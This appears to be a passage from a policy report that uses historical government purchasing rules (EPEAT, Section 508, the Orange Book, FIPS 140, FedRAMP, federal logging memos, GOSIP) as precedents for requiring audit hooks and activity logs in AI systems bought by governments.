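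San Francisco required its computers, laptops and monitors to meet the EPEAT register's standards. MacRumors' *San Francisco to Block Most Municipal Mac Purchases Following Apple's EPEAT Withdrawal* (2012) reports that city officials told a reporter on Monday 9 July that most purchases of Macs would stop. According to Elmer-DeWitt's *Apple working to “refresh” the green PC standards it dropped* (2012), Apple defended its environmental record within hours of the news. By Friday it had called the withdrawal a mistake and restored all 39 products to the register.

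San Francisco spent too little on Apple computers to explain this. Apple made only 1% to 2% of the city's computers, and a 2010 report put the city's spending on them at $45,579, according to Computerwoche's *San Francisco to stop buying Apple computers*. But many schools, businesses and government agencies also insisted on products from the register, according to Fortune's *Stop the presses* (2012), and the federal government had its 95% rule. San Francisco's announcement probably showed Apple what other customers were about to do. A small buyer gains considerable influence by using the same standard as large buyers.

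The episode is weaker evidence that purchase conditions change products. The machines Apple returned to the scheme had met the criteria all along, so returning them involved little cost, and Apple announced no redesign of the glued battery. Its staff also sat on some of the working groups that were updating the criteria. Public buyers kept a reluctant Apple in the scheme, but participating companies can still argue for easier rules.

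### Agencies that ignored the rules

A purchasing requirement can't affect the market if government buyers don't follow it. A 1992 law and a 1999 executive order directed federal agencies to buy Energy Star products or others in the most efficient quarter of the market. Researchers at Berkeley Lab (2002) estimated that initially only about 20% of purchases met those standards. The Alliance to Save Energy, an advocacy group, blamed buyers who didn't know about the law and others who knew about it but ignored it. Little money is at stake in any one purchase. The Department of Energy currently estimates that an Energy Star notebook saves about $10 in electricity over its lifetime compared with a less efficient model.

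States and cities had the same trouble. Harris, Brown and colleagues, in *Energy-Efficient Purchasing by State and Local Government*, contacted more than 40 agencies and found some policies that had been adopted but apparently not carried out. Many jurisdictions had sensibly copied the federal criteria, so manufacturers faced one set of requirements. Enforcing the criteria took persistent staff. Wisconsin energy officials watched the state's purchasing website for bids they could still influence. They found a refrigerator included in a University of Wisconsin request for "student dorm furniture", and the university amended the request to require an Energy Star model. AI embedded in a larger software purchase would be even easier to miss.

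Purchasing officers' indifference may help explain why studies of green procurement find mixed effects, as Chiappinelli and colleagues did for contractors' emissions. Much of the case for spillover rests on Simcoe and Toffel's study of one state's buildings before 2009, because they counted what private customers bought, while Chiappinelli and colleagues and Brogaard and colleagues did not.

The US rules also differ in how easily a new administration can remove them. The 95% rule for EPEAT came from an executive order, which a later president can revoke alone. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14057, by then the main order on sustainable federal purchasing. The duty to buy Energy Star or similarly efficient products is also in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, so repealing it would take an act of Congress. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to check which kind of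 rule applies before redesigning a product for federal buyers.

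## Accessibility standards for software and websites

Another statute, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, requires US agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. It covers software and websites as well as equipment, so it is a closer parallel to AI than sleep modes are. An early dispute in which states invoked Section 508 led Microsoft to build an interface that resembles an audit hook.

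### What Section 508 requires

Congress added Section 508 in 1986. The first version required federal agencies to give workers with and without disabilities equivalent access to electronic office equipment, but left enforcement to the agencies. A losing bidder could challenge a purchase if its own product was accessible and the winner's was not. No bidder had done so by 1996, according to *Guidance from the Graphical User Interface (GUI) Experience* (1996), a history by the National Council on Disability, a federal advisory body. The law's principal author told the Council that the drafters had been "naive".

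Congress rewrote Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act in 1998. The amended law, reproduced in GSA's *Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, as amended*, requires agencies that develop, buy, maintain or use technology to give disabled employees and members of the public access to information comparable to everyone else's. If this would impose an undue burden, the agency must explain why in its purchasing documents and provide the information in another way. Congress also told the Access Board, a federal agency that writes accessibility standards, to issue technical requirements, and gave the officials responsible for the Federal Acquisition Regulation six months to incorporate them. The Board published the first standards on 21 December 2000, and people could file complaints about new purchases starting in June 2001.

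Under Section 508, a disabled person can file a complaint with the agency that bought the technology, and the agency then investigates itself. The person can also sue the agency, but Section 508 provides no claim against the company that made the product. Complaints are rare. In GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, only 15 of 60 agencies reported receiving any in the previous year, and one agency accounted for 81 of the 136 complaints. Pressure on sellers to comply therefore comes mainly from the purchasing office.

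GSA's *List of ART Requirements* includes exceptions for national security systems, older technology and equipment in maintenance areas. An agency can also claim that a requirement would impose an undue burden or fundamentally alter the product. Agencies most often use the "best meets" exception, which lets them buy the product that comes closest to conforming when none on the market fully conforms. Eight agencies alone reported 979 of these exceptions in force, and about half of all agencies don't track them. The exception still favors the most accessible product available, but sellers don't lose sales over accessibility if all their products fall equally short.

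The 2000 standards set separate rules for each type of product, such as software, telephones and desktop computers. Smartphones made those categories obsolete. The U.S. Access Board's *Preamble to the Final Rule* (2017) explains that the revised standards instead set requirements by function. For websites, documents and software, they adopt version 2.0 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the World Wide Web Consortium, an international standards body, had published in 2008. Updating the Section 508 standards took more than a decade, from 2006, when the Board convened an advisory committee, to January 2018, when agencies had to start complying. The Energy Star order did not need this kind of rulemaking because its requirements changed automatically with the label.

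### A European standard written for public buyers

In 2005 the European Commission asked three standards organisations to write accessibility requirements for public purchases of information and communication technology. They aligned the resulting standard, EN 301 549, closely with the Access Board's 2011 draft and published it in 2014. The Board then brought its final rule closer still to the European standard. It wanted companies to be able to meet both sets of requirements with one product, and it expected the larger combined market to attract more accessible products.

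In the three-choice model, a shared standard increases the share of a company's revenue that depends on the same feature. Agreeing on a shared standard can also weaken the requirements. Technology companies urged the Board to follow the European text more closely, while disability groups objected that the European text was weaker in some areas.

Other governments could use the European standard, EN 301 549, without writing their own. CanadaBuys' *Annex H ICT Accessibility Requirements No Hardware* (2022), a Canadian tender document, takes its requirements from it. The standard was voluntary at first, but a 2016 EU directive made it the reference for public bodies' websites and mobile apps. Enforcement against private companies began on 28 June 2025 under a later law, the European Accessibility Act, according to EqualWeb's *EN 301 549*. The purchasing standard thus gave regulators a tested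 text to adopt. Because these laws may also have caused recent improvements in products sold in Europe, the improvements can't simply be counted as spillover from government purchasing.

### Massachusetts, Missouri and Windows 95

Screen readers are programs that turn the contents of a computer screen into speech or braille. They worked well with Microsoft's older operating system, DOS, because nearly everything on the screen was text that another program could easily find in memory. But Windows displayed icons, buttons and menus that a screen reader could not reliably identify. In early 1994 a blind applicant in Massachusetts lost a customer-service job because the employer used Windows and no screen reader was dependable enough for the work.

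Charles Crawford, who ran the Massachusetts Commission for the Blind, had been asking since 1990 for "hooks" in the operating system that screen readers could use. In 1994 he and Judy Brewer, who directed a state project on assistive technology, sought a standard interface through which Windows would tell screen readers what was on the screen. They also wanted Microsoft to let other companies put the Windows logo on their software only if it used the interface, so that buyers could recognise compatible programs.

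The leverage over Microsoft came from an indirect use of Section 508. To keep receiving federal grants for assistive technology, states had to certify that they were complying with the section or working towards compliance, and an order by the Massachusetts governor repeated its principles. A state representative warned that a multimillion-dollar contract for Microsoft products would fall through without significant progress by 1 July 1995. The National Council on Disability reports that Missouri imposed an embargo on Windows 95 for several months and that 15 other state projects asked about joining one. In his article for the American Foundation for the Blind, Paul Schroeder, who took part in the talks with Microsoft, recalls only possible refusals by Massachusetts and Missouri.

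On 25 January 1995, a Microsoft senior vice president promised in writing to add the hooks. The Council, which had itself pressed Microsoft, concluded that nobody could know what had changed the company's position. Many of the advocates it interviewed credited the threatened embargoes, but Microsoft was also getting bad press just before a major launch.

The events of that November are better evidence. Microsoft had fallen behind on the promised work, and a developer job essential to it had been vacant for more than ten months. Massachusetts officials said they would consider this in future purchases. Within two weeks, Microsoft had filled the job and added several more developers to the team. The company may have been about to hire anyway, but the threat and the response were much closer together than in January.

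The interface, Active Accessibility, still came out almost two years after the state's deadline. Microsoft dates the release to May 1997. Progress was also easy to reverse. That autumn the company released Internet Explorer 4.0, which Schroeder describes as a dramatic step backwards for blind users. Microsoft fixed the problems in the next version after another round of protest.

### Why an accessibility interface resembles an audit hook

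Before Active Accessibility, screen readers could find much of the text on a Windows screen but could not interpret many of the icons and buttons. Active Accessibility let developers attach a description to each of these elements for an outside program to read aloud (Microsoft, 1997).

Federal standards now require this kind of interface. Under the rule reproduced in Corada's *502.3 Accessibility Services*, an operating system or similar platform must offer documented services that let applications work with assistive technology. Software must be able to determine each object's name, role and state, among other properties. For a tick-box on a benefits form, these might be "I have children", "checkbox" and "not ticked". Outside software must also be able to change settings the user can change, so a screen reader can tick the box as well as read it.

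An audit hook for AI would be much like this interface. The seller builds and documents it, but other companies can write the software that uses it, so the buyer doesn't have to rely on the seller's tools. Microsoft also had little reason to confine the interface to a government-only version of Windows. In terms of the three-choice model, the interface cost something to develop but probably very little to run, while a second version would have been expensive to maintain.

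The comparison between accessibility and AI monitoring is weaker for the information that software exposes. A screen reader can report only the labels that developers supply, and missing or wrong names, roles and values are still among the five most common defects on federal agencies' most-viewed web pages. A blind user quickly discovers an unlabelled button, but a benefits office might never notice that an AI system's interface had omitted a database query. Software can also read whether a box is ticked, whereas the reason a model put an application in one pile may not exist anywhere as a single item that software can read. Accessibility standards are therefore a better precedent for requiring access to files, queries and outputs than for requiring access to reasons.

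### The seller's accessibility report, line by line

Buyers usually learn whether a product meets the standards from an accessibility conformance report, which the seller produces by completing a form called the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT). The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, supplies the blank form. Schneider Geospatial's *Property Portal*, a report on a property records search website, shows how the opening lines of such a report work.

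| Line | What the seller enters | What the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | "Property Portal", with a web address but no version number | Whether this is the product on offer, though not whether it has changed since |
| Contact | A named employee and an email address | Whether anyone answers |
| Standards | WCAG 2.2 and the revised Section 508 standards | Whether these cover the buyer's own requirements |
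| Testing | Browser versions, screen readers and other tools | The results, but only by repeating the tests |
| Each criterion | "Supports", "partially supports", "does not support" or "not applicable" | The claim, by testing the relevant feature |
| Remarks | An explanation of the answer and any known defects | Whether the explanation addresses the criterion |

The last two lines repeat for every criterion. Under "Name, Role, Value", for example, a seller might enter "partially supports" and remark that screen readers can't identify the calendar button.

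The form does not require anyone outside the company to confirm these answers. According to the trade association's instructions, reproduced in Enterprise Health (2025), the form is meant to help buyers make "preliminary assessments". Sellers must follow the instructions to use the VPAT name, but this rule covers the format of the answers, not whether they are true. AI companies' model and system cards, which describe their models and tests, are also self-declarations.

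### How accurate the reports are

*Assessing the Accuracy of Vendor-Supplied Accessibility Documentation* (DeLancey, 2015) compared 17 accessibility reports from companies that sold databases and other online products to a university library with automated scans of those products. Each scan covered the product's main page, a page of search results and a full-text article. The reports contained 272 answers, of which the scanner could test 189. In 37 of those 189 cases (19.6%), it found defects where the seller had claimed full compliance or said the criterion did not apply. Only one of the 17 reports had no such discrepancy.

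The true error rate was probably higher, because the scan missed defects on other pages and the 189 answers included some that could not count as overclaims, since the seller had already admitted a problem. False alarms are a smaller concern because DeLancey checked every reported defect by hand. The sample was small and came from one library's suppliers, so the figure may not hold for software in general.

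Some sellers seemed not to understand the questions. One claimed that users could skip repetitive navigation links because its pages "can be bookmarked". Only one company had published its report. Another took nine months to send one, and a third forbade the library from scanning its product. Sellers of AI systems could also refuse to let buyers test them unless the contract gives buyers that right.

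Even an accurate report would not guarantee a usable product. DeLancey cites a study in which the WCAG criteria alone would have missed more than two thirds of the website problems that disabled users found. In interviews for *Voluntary Product Accessibility Templates*, librarians, accessibility specialists and procurement officers described the reports as useful, but closer to marketing than to rigorous documentation. Contractors also overstated their products' accessibility before the form existed. In the early 1990s, federal buyers often discovered this only when the software reached employees' desks.

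### What federal agencies found in 2025

Since 2022 the law has required a yearly government-wide assessment. For fiscal year 2025, GSA collected answers from 60 agencies and 152 of their subdivisions, while 43 other agencies did not respond. The agencies reported their own test results, which GSA converted into scores. The average conformance score was 1.96 out of 5, and an agency that had tested nothing could score zero.

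| Technology | Share tested in the past year | Share of tested items that fully conformed |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | 37% | 72% |
| Internal web pages | 53% | 65% |
| Electronic documents | 25% | 38% |
| Software | 5% | 47% |
| Hardware | 4% | 83% |

Agencies had therefore confirmed full conformance for only about 2% of their software. The high figures for web pages may partly reflect which pages agencies chose to test. When GSA asked about each agency's ten most-viewed public pages, only 37% fully conformed, along with 41% of the most-viewed internal pages. Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA’s latest Section 508 assessment* gives the previous year's figures as 23% and 20%. GSA warns against treating the increase as progress because fewer agencies responded and reporting rules had changed.

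Few people work on Section 508. Of the 60 agencies, 17 had a full-time manager for it, 35 had a part-time manager who spent an average of 8.9 hours a week on it, and eight had none. The agencies and their subdivisions together reported the equivalent of 417 full-time staff, including contractors.

Almost half of agencies said they nearly always included accessibility requirements in their solicitations, but only 30% nearly always verified what the seller delivered. Agencies with stronger purchasing practices did not have meaningfully better conformance. This result is discouraging for purchase conditions, but many of the failures were in web pages and documents that agencies may have produced themselves, which would make those failures poor evidence about the products the agencies bought.

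### Better products or more paperwork

The best evidence for Section 508 comes from Microsoft. The first screen reader for Windows appeared in 1992, seven years after Windows itself, and its maker had little help from Microsoft. Microsoft's *Windows XP Most Accessible Version of Windows Operating System Ever Released* (2001) describes working closely with the makers of such tools during development, so that compatible products would be ready at launch. Private customers bought the same operating system, so they got the improvements too.

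The change also seems to have lasted. When Massachusetts later planned to adopt OpenDocument, a file format that Microsoft's competitors supported, disability advocates objected. Computerworld's *Massachusetts OpenDocument plans questioned by disabled* reported that no prominent program using the format worked as well with assistive technology as Microsoft's products. By then, Microsoft had a 40-person accessibility team.

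But states made the crucial threats in 1994 and 1995, before the enforceable standards existed, and targeted one dominant company over a specific feature. If the general duty in Section 508 had been enough to change the market, the competing programs should have been accessible too. The later evidence fits the paperwork explanation better, since sellers complete reports that agencies call unreliable and agencies often accept products without testing them. The law's total effect on private products is unknown because there is no comparison group like Simcoe and Toffel's matched cities.

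GSA now recommends that agencies reject deliverables that fail the standards and consider a seller's accessibility record when renewing contracts. Massachusetts similarly warned Microsoft that it would consider the company's record in future purchases.

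## Security standards, from audit trails to cloud logging

The closest precedent for requiring activity logs is the US Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, published in August 1983 and usually called the Orange Book after its cover. It set security requirements for computers that many people share. Systems in its class C2 had to keep an audit trail, an activity log for security purposes. The log had to record logins, the opening and deletion of files, and administrators' actions, along with the date, the time, the user and whether the attempt succeeded. The system also had to protect the log from tampering.

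### The Orange Book and class C2

The department spent much of the 1970s paying contractors to build secure systems. Officials then decided to publish criteria and evaluate the products that computer companies already sold, as Lipner (2015) describes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. A centre inside the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, examined each product and assigned it a class. Lipner reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later led Microsoft's work on secure software development.

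The centre completed 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same products.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users decide who may open their files | 1 |
| C2 | Each user is individually accountable through an audit trail | 32 |
| B1 | The system enforces secrecy labels, whatever its users want | 28 |
| B2, B3 and A1 | The design meets stricter rules, up to formal verification | 15 |

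The officials behind the criteria cared most about the secrecy labels, which stop a program from copying top-secret information into a file that less trusted users can read. They included C2 because most existing products had no such labels, and they expected companies to move to higher ratings quickly as demand grew. By 1990 it was clear that commercial customers did not want the labels, and few government customers were buying the more secure systems either. That year, Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-security evaluation of a major company's product because the market was too small.

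The centre then concentrated on C2. A 1987 policy required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems, and the centre promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". Companies responded, though many were late. The centre had completed 30 evaluations across all classes by the end of 1992 and completed another 46 in the next six years, including 17 in 1994. Eventually, almost every commercial operating system available to government customers had been through a C2 evaluation.

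Most companies submitted their standard operating system, so private customers got the same audit trail. This is the single-product outcome in the three-choice model. Whether the policy caused this outcome is less certain. Lipner leaves open whether companies would have added the C2 features anyway, and there are signs that some would have. Three competing add-on products already offered extra security controls for IBM mainframes before the Orange Book appeared, which suggests that some customers would pay for such controls.

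### Slow evaluations and the end of the scheme

An early draft of the criteria named one of those add-ons, IBM's RACF, as a likely C2 product, but in 1984 the evaluators rated it C1. People involved at the time said that RACF did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones, and IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the system too much. A competing add-on, ACF2, had the protection and was rated C2.

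Companies and evaluators also argued about whether the audit trail had to cover messages between running programs, or machine-room operators who could touch the hardware. A 1988 entry in their online forum defined "security relevant" as anything the evaluators felt might be relevant to security. Under the Orange Book, C2 systems needed little documentation, but evaluators came to require detailed design documents, and companies hired people to write them for the evaluators. A buyer who asks for a "complete" log of an AI system's steps could expect similar arguments over what counts as a step.

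Security evaluations took so long that a product could be close to replacement by the time it was rated. Microsoft released Windows NT 4.0 in 1996, but it didn't receive its C2 rating until the end of 1999, shortly before Windows 2000 replaced it.

The scheme accepted only US companies, so other countries set up their own, and companies that sold abroad needed two evaluations. In 1999 governments agreed on a shared replacement, the Common Criteria. By then independent researchers were finding security holes in commercial products, and the evaluated products did no better than the others. In 2014 the US body responsible for Common Criteria evaluations concluded that examining whole operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the cost. It limited future evaluations to narrow tests of specific features.

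Later data also suggest that a certificate offers limited assurance. *sec-certs* (2023) matched Common Criteria certificates with a public vulnerability database and found at least one vulnerability for 88 of 1,631 active certificates, or about 5%. The true share is probably higher, because the database contains only reported flaws. About 41% of the vulnerabilities in the study were public before the certification date.

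Lipner judges that the Orange Book did more harm than good. He thinks the government was too small a part of the market to change how companies built products, and that the scheme diverted researchers and companies into work customers never valued. However, C2's features did become common, so the requirement closest to existing commercial practice had the most lasting success.

### Encryption modules and the certificate for one version

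A federal agency that uses encryption to protect its information must use cryptographic modules that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has validated against the FIPS 140 standard. A cryptographic module is the part of a product, such as a chip or a piece of software, that encrypts data, creates keys or checks digital signatures.

NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the validation procedure. The company hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module and sends the results, with a letter recommending approval, to a validation programme run by NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. NIST sometimes charges a fee, and staff check the file for problems before it joins the review queue. The reviewers send comments, and the laboratory answers them, sometimes after further tests. If the module passes a final check, the programme issues a numbered certificate.

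ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that certification under the current version, FIPS 140-3, can easily cost more than $200,000 and takes 18 to 30 months. NIST staff and their industry partners concede in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) that the time needed is "often incompatible with industry requirements", partly because much of the work is manual. They are developing software to automate some of it.

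The programme began accepting modules under FIPS 140-3 in 2022. *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, by the certification consultancy Corsec, reports that only 19 had finished when the programme announced in 2024 that it would speed up the process by issuing provisional certificates for modules submitted before that year. In slides for a conference on encryption software, Lawlor (2025) says this did not help much, counts 236 modules in process in September 2025, and estimates that the whole programme had about 15 people.

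The queue has shortened since then. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) listed 244 modules in July 2026, and NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 183 on 23 November. Individual waits can still be long. Archer's *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (2026) announced that the software company SafeLogic had submitted a module on 19 May 2026. Six months later, SafeLogic was still exchanging comments with the reviewers through its laboratory.

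These delays matter most when someone discovers a security flaw in a certified module. The company may be able to repair the flaw within days, but the certificate covers only the version the laboratory tested. An agency must then choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a repaired module that nobody has validated. Federal rules require agencies both to use validated modules and to install security patches, so they sometimes can't comply with both.

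FedRAMP (2025), the federal programme that reviews the security of cloud services, addressed this conflict in a policy on cryptographic modules that generally favours patching. A cloud provider may follow a validated module's "update stream", which contains the latest fixes, validated or not, but must keep evidence that each major new version goes to the validation programme within six months of release. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) keeps this approach and accepts an update stream even for Class D certifications, where validated modules are compulsory. The exception does not cover newly added encryption algorithms, which have never been validated.

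A certificate for one version of an AI model would create the same conflict whenever the developer released a safety fix. FedRAMP's solution would be fairly easy to copy, since it lets the seller install the fix immediately and sets a deadline for testing it. It would work less well if a small update could change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the fix.

### Separate clouds for government

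Under FedRAMP, an independent assessor examines a cloud service before a federal agency or the programme itself authorises it, then reassesses it periodically. Other agencies can rely on the same assessment. As with the catalogue contracts described earlier, a seller does the work once and gains access to many buyers.

FedRAMP notes that most commercial providers in the programme serve both government and private customers, and that some run a separate copy of the service for government. That copy may still share much of its software and hardware with the commercial one. Private customers would get any security improvements made to the shared parts, but not settings applied only to the government copy.

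FedRAMP aims to minimize the need for separate instances, because running different encryption for different customers makes a service more complicated. The preference for patches helps with this. If providers had to keep an old certified module for agencies while private customers got the patched one, the government-only version could be less secure than the ordinary product.

### The log that revealed the 2023 email intrusion

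In May and June 2023, hackers broke into the Microsoft-hosted email accounts of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, describes the attackers as a group affiliated with China in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). They had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, which let them forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. A separate flaw in Microsoft's systems made these tokens work on email accounts at almost any organisation.

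The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did because its security staff used MailItemsAccessed, a log that tracks access to mailboxes. They had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that searched the log for suspicious access. On 15 June staff noticed anomalies, and the next day the rule produced several alerts. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that same day. Microsoft then found the 21 other organisations. By the time the intrusion ended, the hackers had been inside some mailboxes for at least six weeks and had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

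Only customers who paid for Microsoft's premium audit service could see the log, so a customer on a cheaper plan could not have run the State Department's check. The State Department had the service through an expensive government licence known as G5. The business plan that included detailed logs cost $57 per user per month, according to a July 2023 news report reposted in Creative Collaboration's *Microsoft to stop locking vital security logs behind $57-per-user monthly plan* (2023).

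In July 2023, Microsoft promised in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that customers of its standard audit service would get the email-access log, along with over 30 further kinds of record that only premium customers had received until then. It also extended the default retention period for standard logs from 90 to 180 days. Standard customers in both business and government would pay nothing extra.

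Delivery took much longer than the announcement suggested. Microsoft said the first eleven logs became generally available in November 2023 and covered a video service and a workplace social network. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) quoted a security specialist who had learned that standard customers would not get MailItemsAccessed until September 2024. Federal agencies had priority. After a six-month pilot, CISA, the US agency for civilian cybersecurity, announced that every agency using Microsoft's audit service would get the expanded logs, whatever its licence, and that Microsoft would switch them on automatically.

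The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. The board recommended that all cloud providers supply a minimum set of audit logs by default, at no extra charge.

A logging feature that had protected a government customer thus became standard for private customers around the world. However, a purchase condition was not the main cause. Microsoft was already selling the log to government and private customers, and included it in the standard service after an embarrassing attack, public criticism and talks with CISA and customers.

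The episode also shows a gap in the three-choice model, which assumes that a seller either gives private customers a log or does not. Microsoft could make more money by charging extra for it. If a government only requires its agencies to have logs, it may increase sales of the premium plan and do nothing for customers on the standard one. To reach those customers, the condition would have to require the log in the product's standard edition. For AI systems, a buyer would need to check both whether the activity log exists and which plan includes it.

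### The 2021 logging order

Agencies were already required to improve their logs when the hackers attacked. In 2021, after attackers had entered several agencies through compromised software from the company SolarWinds, OMB issued memorandum M-21-31. It specified which events agencies had to record and how long they had to keep the records, and defined levels of progress from tier 0 ("not effective") to tier 3 ("advanced"). Agencies had to reach tier 3 by August 2023.

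The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 23 agencies that month. Three had reached tier 3, three were at tier 1, and 17 were at tier 0. FedScoop's *Only 3 agencies have hit deadline for cyber event logging standards* lists the three at tier 3 as the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. Officials at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration attributed their success partly to work that had begun before the order. The agencies told GAO that their main difficulties in preparing for incidents were staff shortages, technical problems with logging, and limits on sharing threat information.

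The State Department, which had caught the hackers two months earlier, was not among the three. The tiers mainly measured how much an agency recorded and kept, while the State Department succeeded because a few people had chosen one useful log and written a good rule for searching it.

The order applied to agencies and did not require software companies to include logs in their standard products. CISA said that Microsoft's newly free logs would help more agencies comply, which implies that the price of the premium service had been an obstacle for some.

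Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that the accumulated data also became costly to maintain and that agencies needed advanced tools to make sense of it. OMB withdrew the order on 22 May 2026. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, OMB Director Vought (2026) credited the order with improving basic capabilities, but said that keeping vast quantities of data "without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

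Under the new memorandum, agencies should focus on logs that help them detect attacks as they happen or investigate them afterwards. Logs must have accurate timestamps and show, among other things, who performed an operation and which data they opened, changed or destroyed. These requirements also apply to systems that contractors run for an agency. Logs must be immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The memorandum is somewhat inconsistent on this point, because the level that agencies must eventually reach requires only three months of searchable logs.

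OMB withdrew the old order immediately, but the new deadlines depend on technical guidance that CISA had 90 days to write. Agencies then have 320 days to reach the required level. One analyst who spoke to CyberScoop questioned the harm this gap might cause, while another observer praised the new approach.

A government that requires AI logs could easily repeat the mistake of 2021. An AI system that takes many small steps can produce far more records than anyone will read, and the agency has to pay to store them.

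### Declaring security or proving it

The Orange Book and FIPS 140 were slow because they relied on outside examiners. The Defense Department long relied on contractors to declare for themselves that their own computer networks were secure. Contractors that held sensitive but unclassified military information had to meet 110 security requirements, including keeping audit logs, and later had to score their own compliance and report the result.

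Some of the scores were badly wrong. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that the correct score was −142. The company corrected its score in June 2023, after the government had served it with a subpoena. The Justice Department announced in March 2025 that MORSECORP had agreed to pay $4.6 million to resolve allegations under the False Claims Act. In an earlier case, the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a former employee's claims that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements.

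These settlements make false declarations riskier, but they depend on someone discovering the falsehood. An employee reported Aerojet Rocketdyne, and a consultant assessed MORSECORP's network.

The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it began to include in new contracts in November 2025. Contractors with the least sensitive information still assess themselves every year. Many with more sensitive information will need an independent assessment every three years, and government assessors examine the networks that need the most protection. Subcontractors that handle the information must also meet the requirements. CMMC thus reserves the expensive checks for cases where an error would do the most harm, and a buyer of AI systems could do the same. It is weaker evidence about spillover because it changes how contractors protect their networks,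 but not necessarily the products they sell.

For commercial software, the government tried relying on self-declaration alone. In September 2022, OMB told agencies to obtain statements from software producers that they followed certain secure development practices. According to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*, the White House approved a common form for these statements in March 2024. Agencies could also ask for a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components and helps buyers check whether a newly discovered flaw affects the program.

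OMB cancelled the requirement on 23 January 2026. In a memorandum quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), OMB called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and that the policy had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs. The form is now optional, and each agency decides whether to ask for component lists, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026). OMB could cancel the requirement easily because it had never become part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had already dropped a plan to add it.

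Lipner, the Orange Book's historian, disagreed with OMB about the burden. Writing as executive director of SAFECode, a software security industry association, he said in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that companies with mature security programmes would almost certainly meet the requirements already, and that they only had to sign a statement. SAFECode's main concern had been that the form covered too few practices. If he is right, any benefit would have come from weaker companies, which were also the most likely to sign without changing anything.

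Lipner's stronger argument for the form was that a company could satisfy every agency with a single declaration. Agencies that write their own requirements may now ask for different things, and a company will have to complete separate paperwork for each. That loses the advantage of a shared standard, which the Access Board had sought by aligning its accessibility rules with Europe's.

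## Purchasing mandates the market did not follow

From 1990, US agencies had to buy network products that met a particular family of standards. The standards did not catch on, even though the European Community, Japan, Australia and others had also adopted them, and the United States dropped its requirement within five years. Government buying also failed, to varying degrees, to spread the Ada programming language, the Clipper encryption chip and a new version of internet addressing.

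### GOSIP and the internet protocols

In the 1980s, two families of network protocols, the agreed rules computers use to exchange data, competed to connect machines from different makers. An international committee designed one, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Researchers working for the US Defense Department designed the other, TCP/IP, which the internet still uses.

The US government chose OSI for its own purchases. Its Government OSI Profile (GOSIP) selected a compatible set of options from the many that OSI allowed. From 15 August 1990, agencies had to specify GOSIP when they bought network products with functions equivalent to those it covered. The government also intended to influence the wider market. NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), the revised text of the standard, lists stimulating the development of commercial OSI products among its main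 objectives.

The GOSIP rule left agencies many ways to keep using other protocols. Cerf and Mills (1990), in *Explaining the Role of GOSIP*, told agencies that it covered new networks and major upgrades but not equipment already installed. An agency that bought OSI protocols could also buy others for the same network without a waiver. Otherwise, an agency head could waive the rule if compliance would harm the agency's mission or cost it money that savings elsewhere in government did not offset, but the agency had to publish the waiver. NIST, which issued the standard, had no power to enforce it. Cerf, who had co-designed TCP/IP, recalled in *GOSIP & compliance* (2022) that the 1990 document was written to let agencies use TCP/IP indefinitely while OSI matured.

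Sellers found the rule just as easy to satisfy. Bill Nowicki worked on TCP/IP at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, which also had a team building OSI software. He remembers a NASA network manager, Milo Medin, pointing out that a seller only had to show it could supply OSI, and that no agency had to buy it. Sun's revenue from OSI was "fairly trivial", Nowicki (2022) writes, while TCP/IP came free with the operating system. Carpenter (2013), in *OSI*, had heard instead that agencies had to order and pay for the software but didn't have to open the box. The official text fits Carpenter's version better. Both men were writing decades later, but in both accounts a seller could comply with a product that nobody ran. In the three-choice model, Sun's OSI software was a government-only version that was cheap to keep separate because it was an optional extra.

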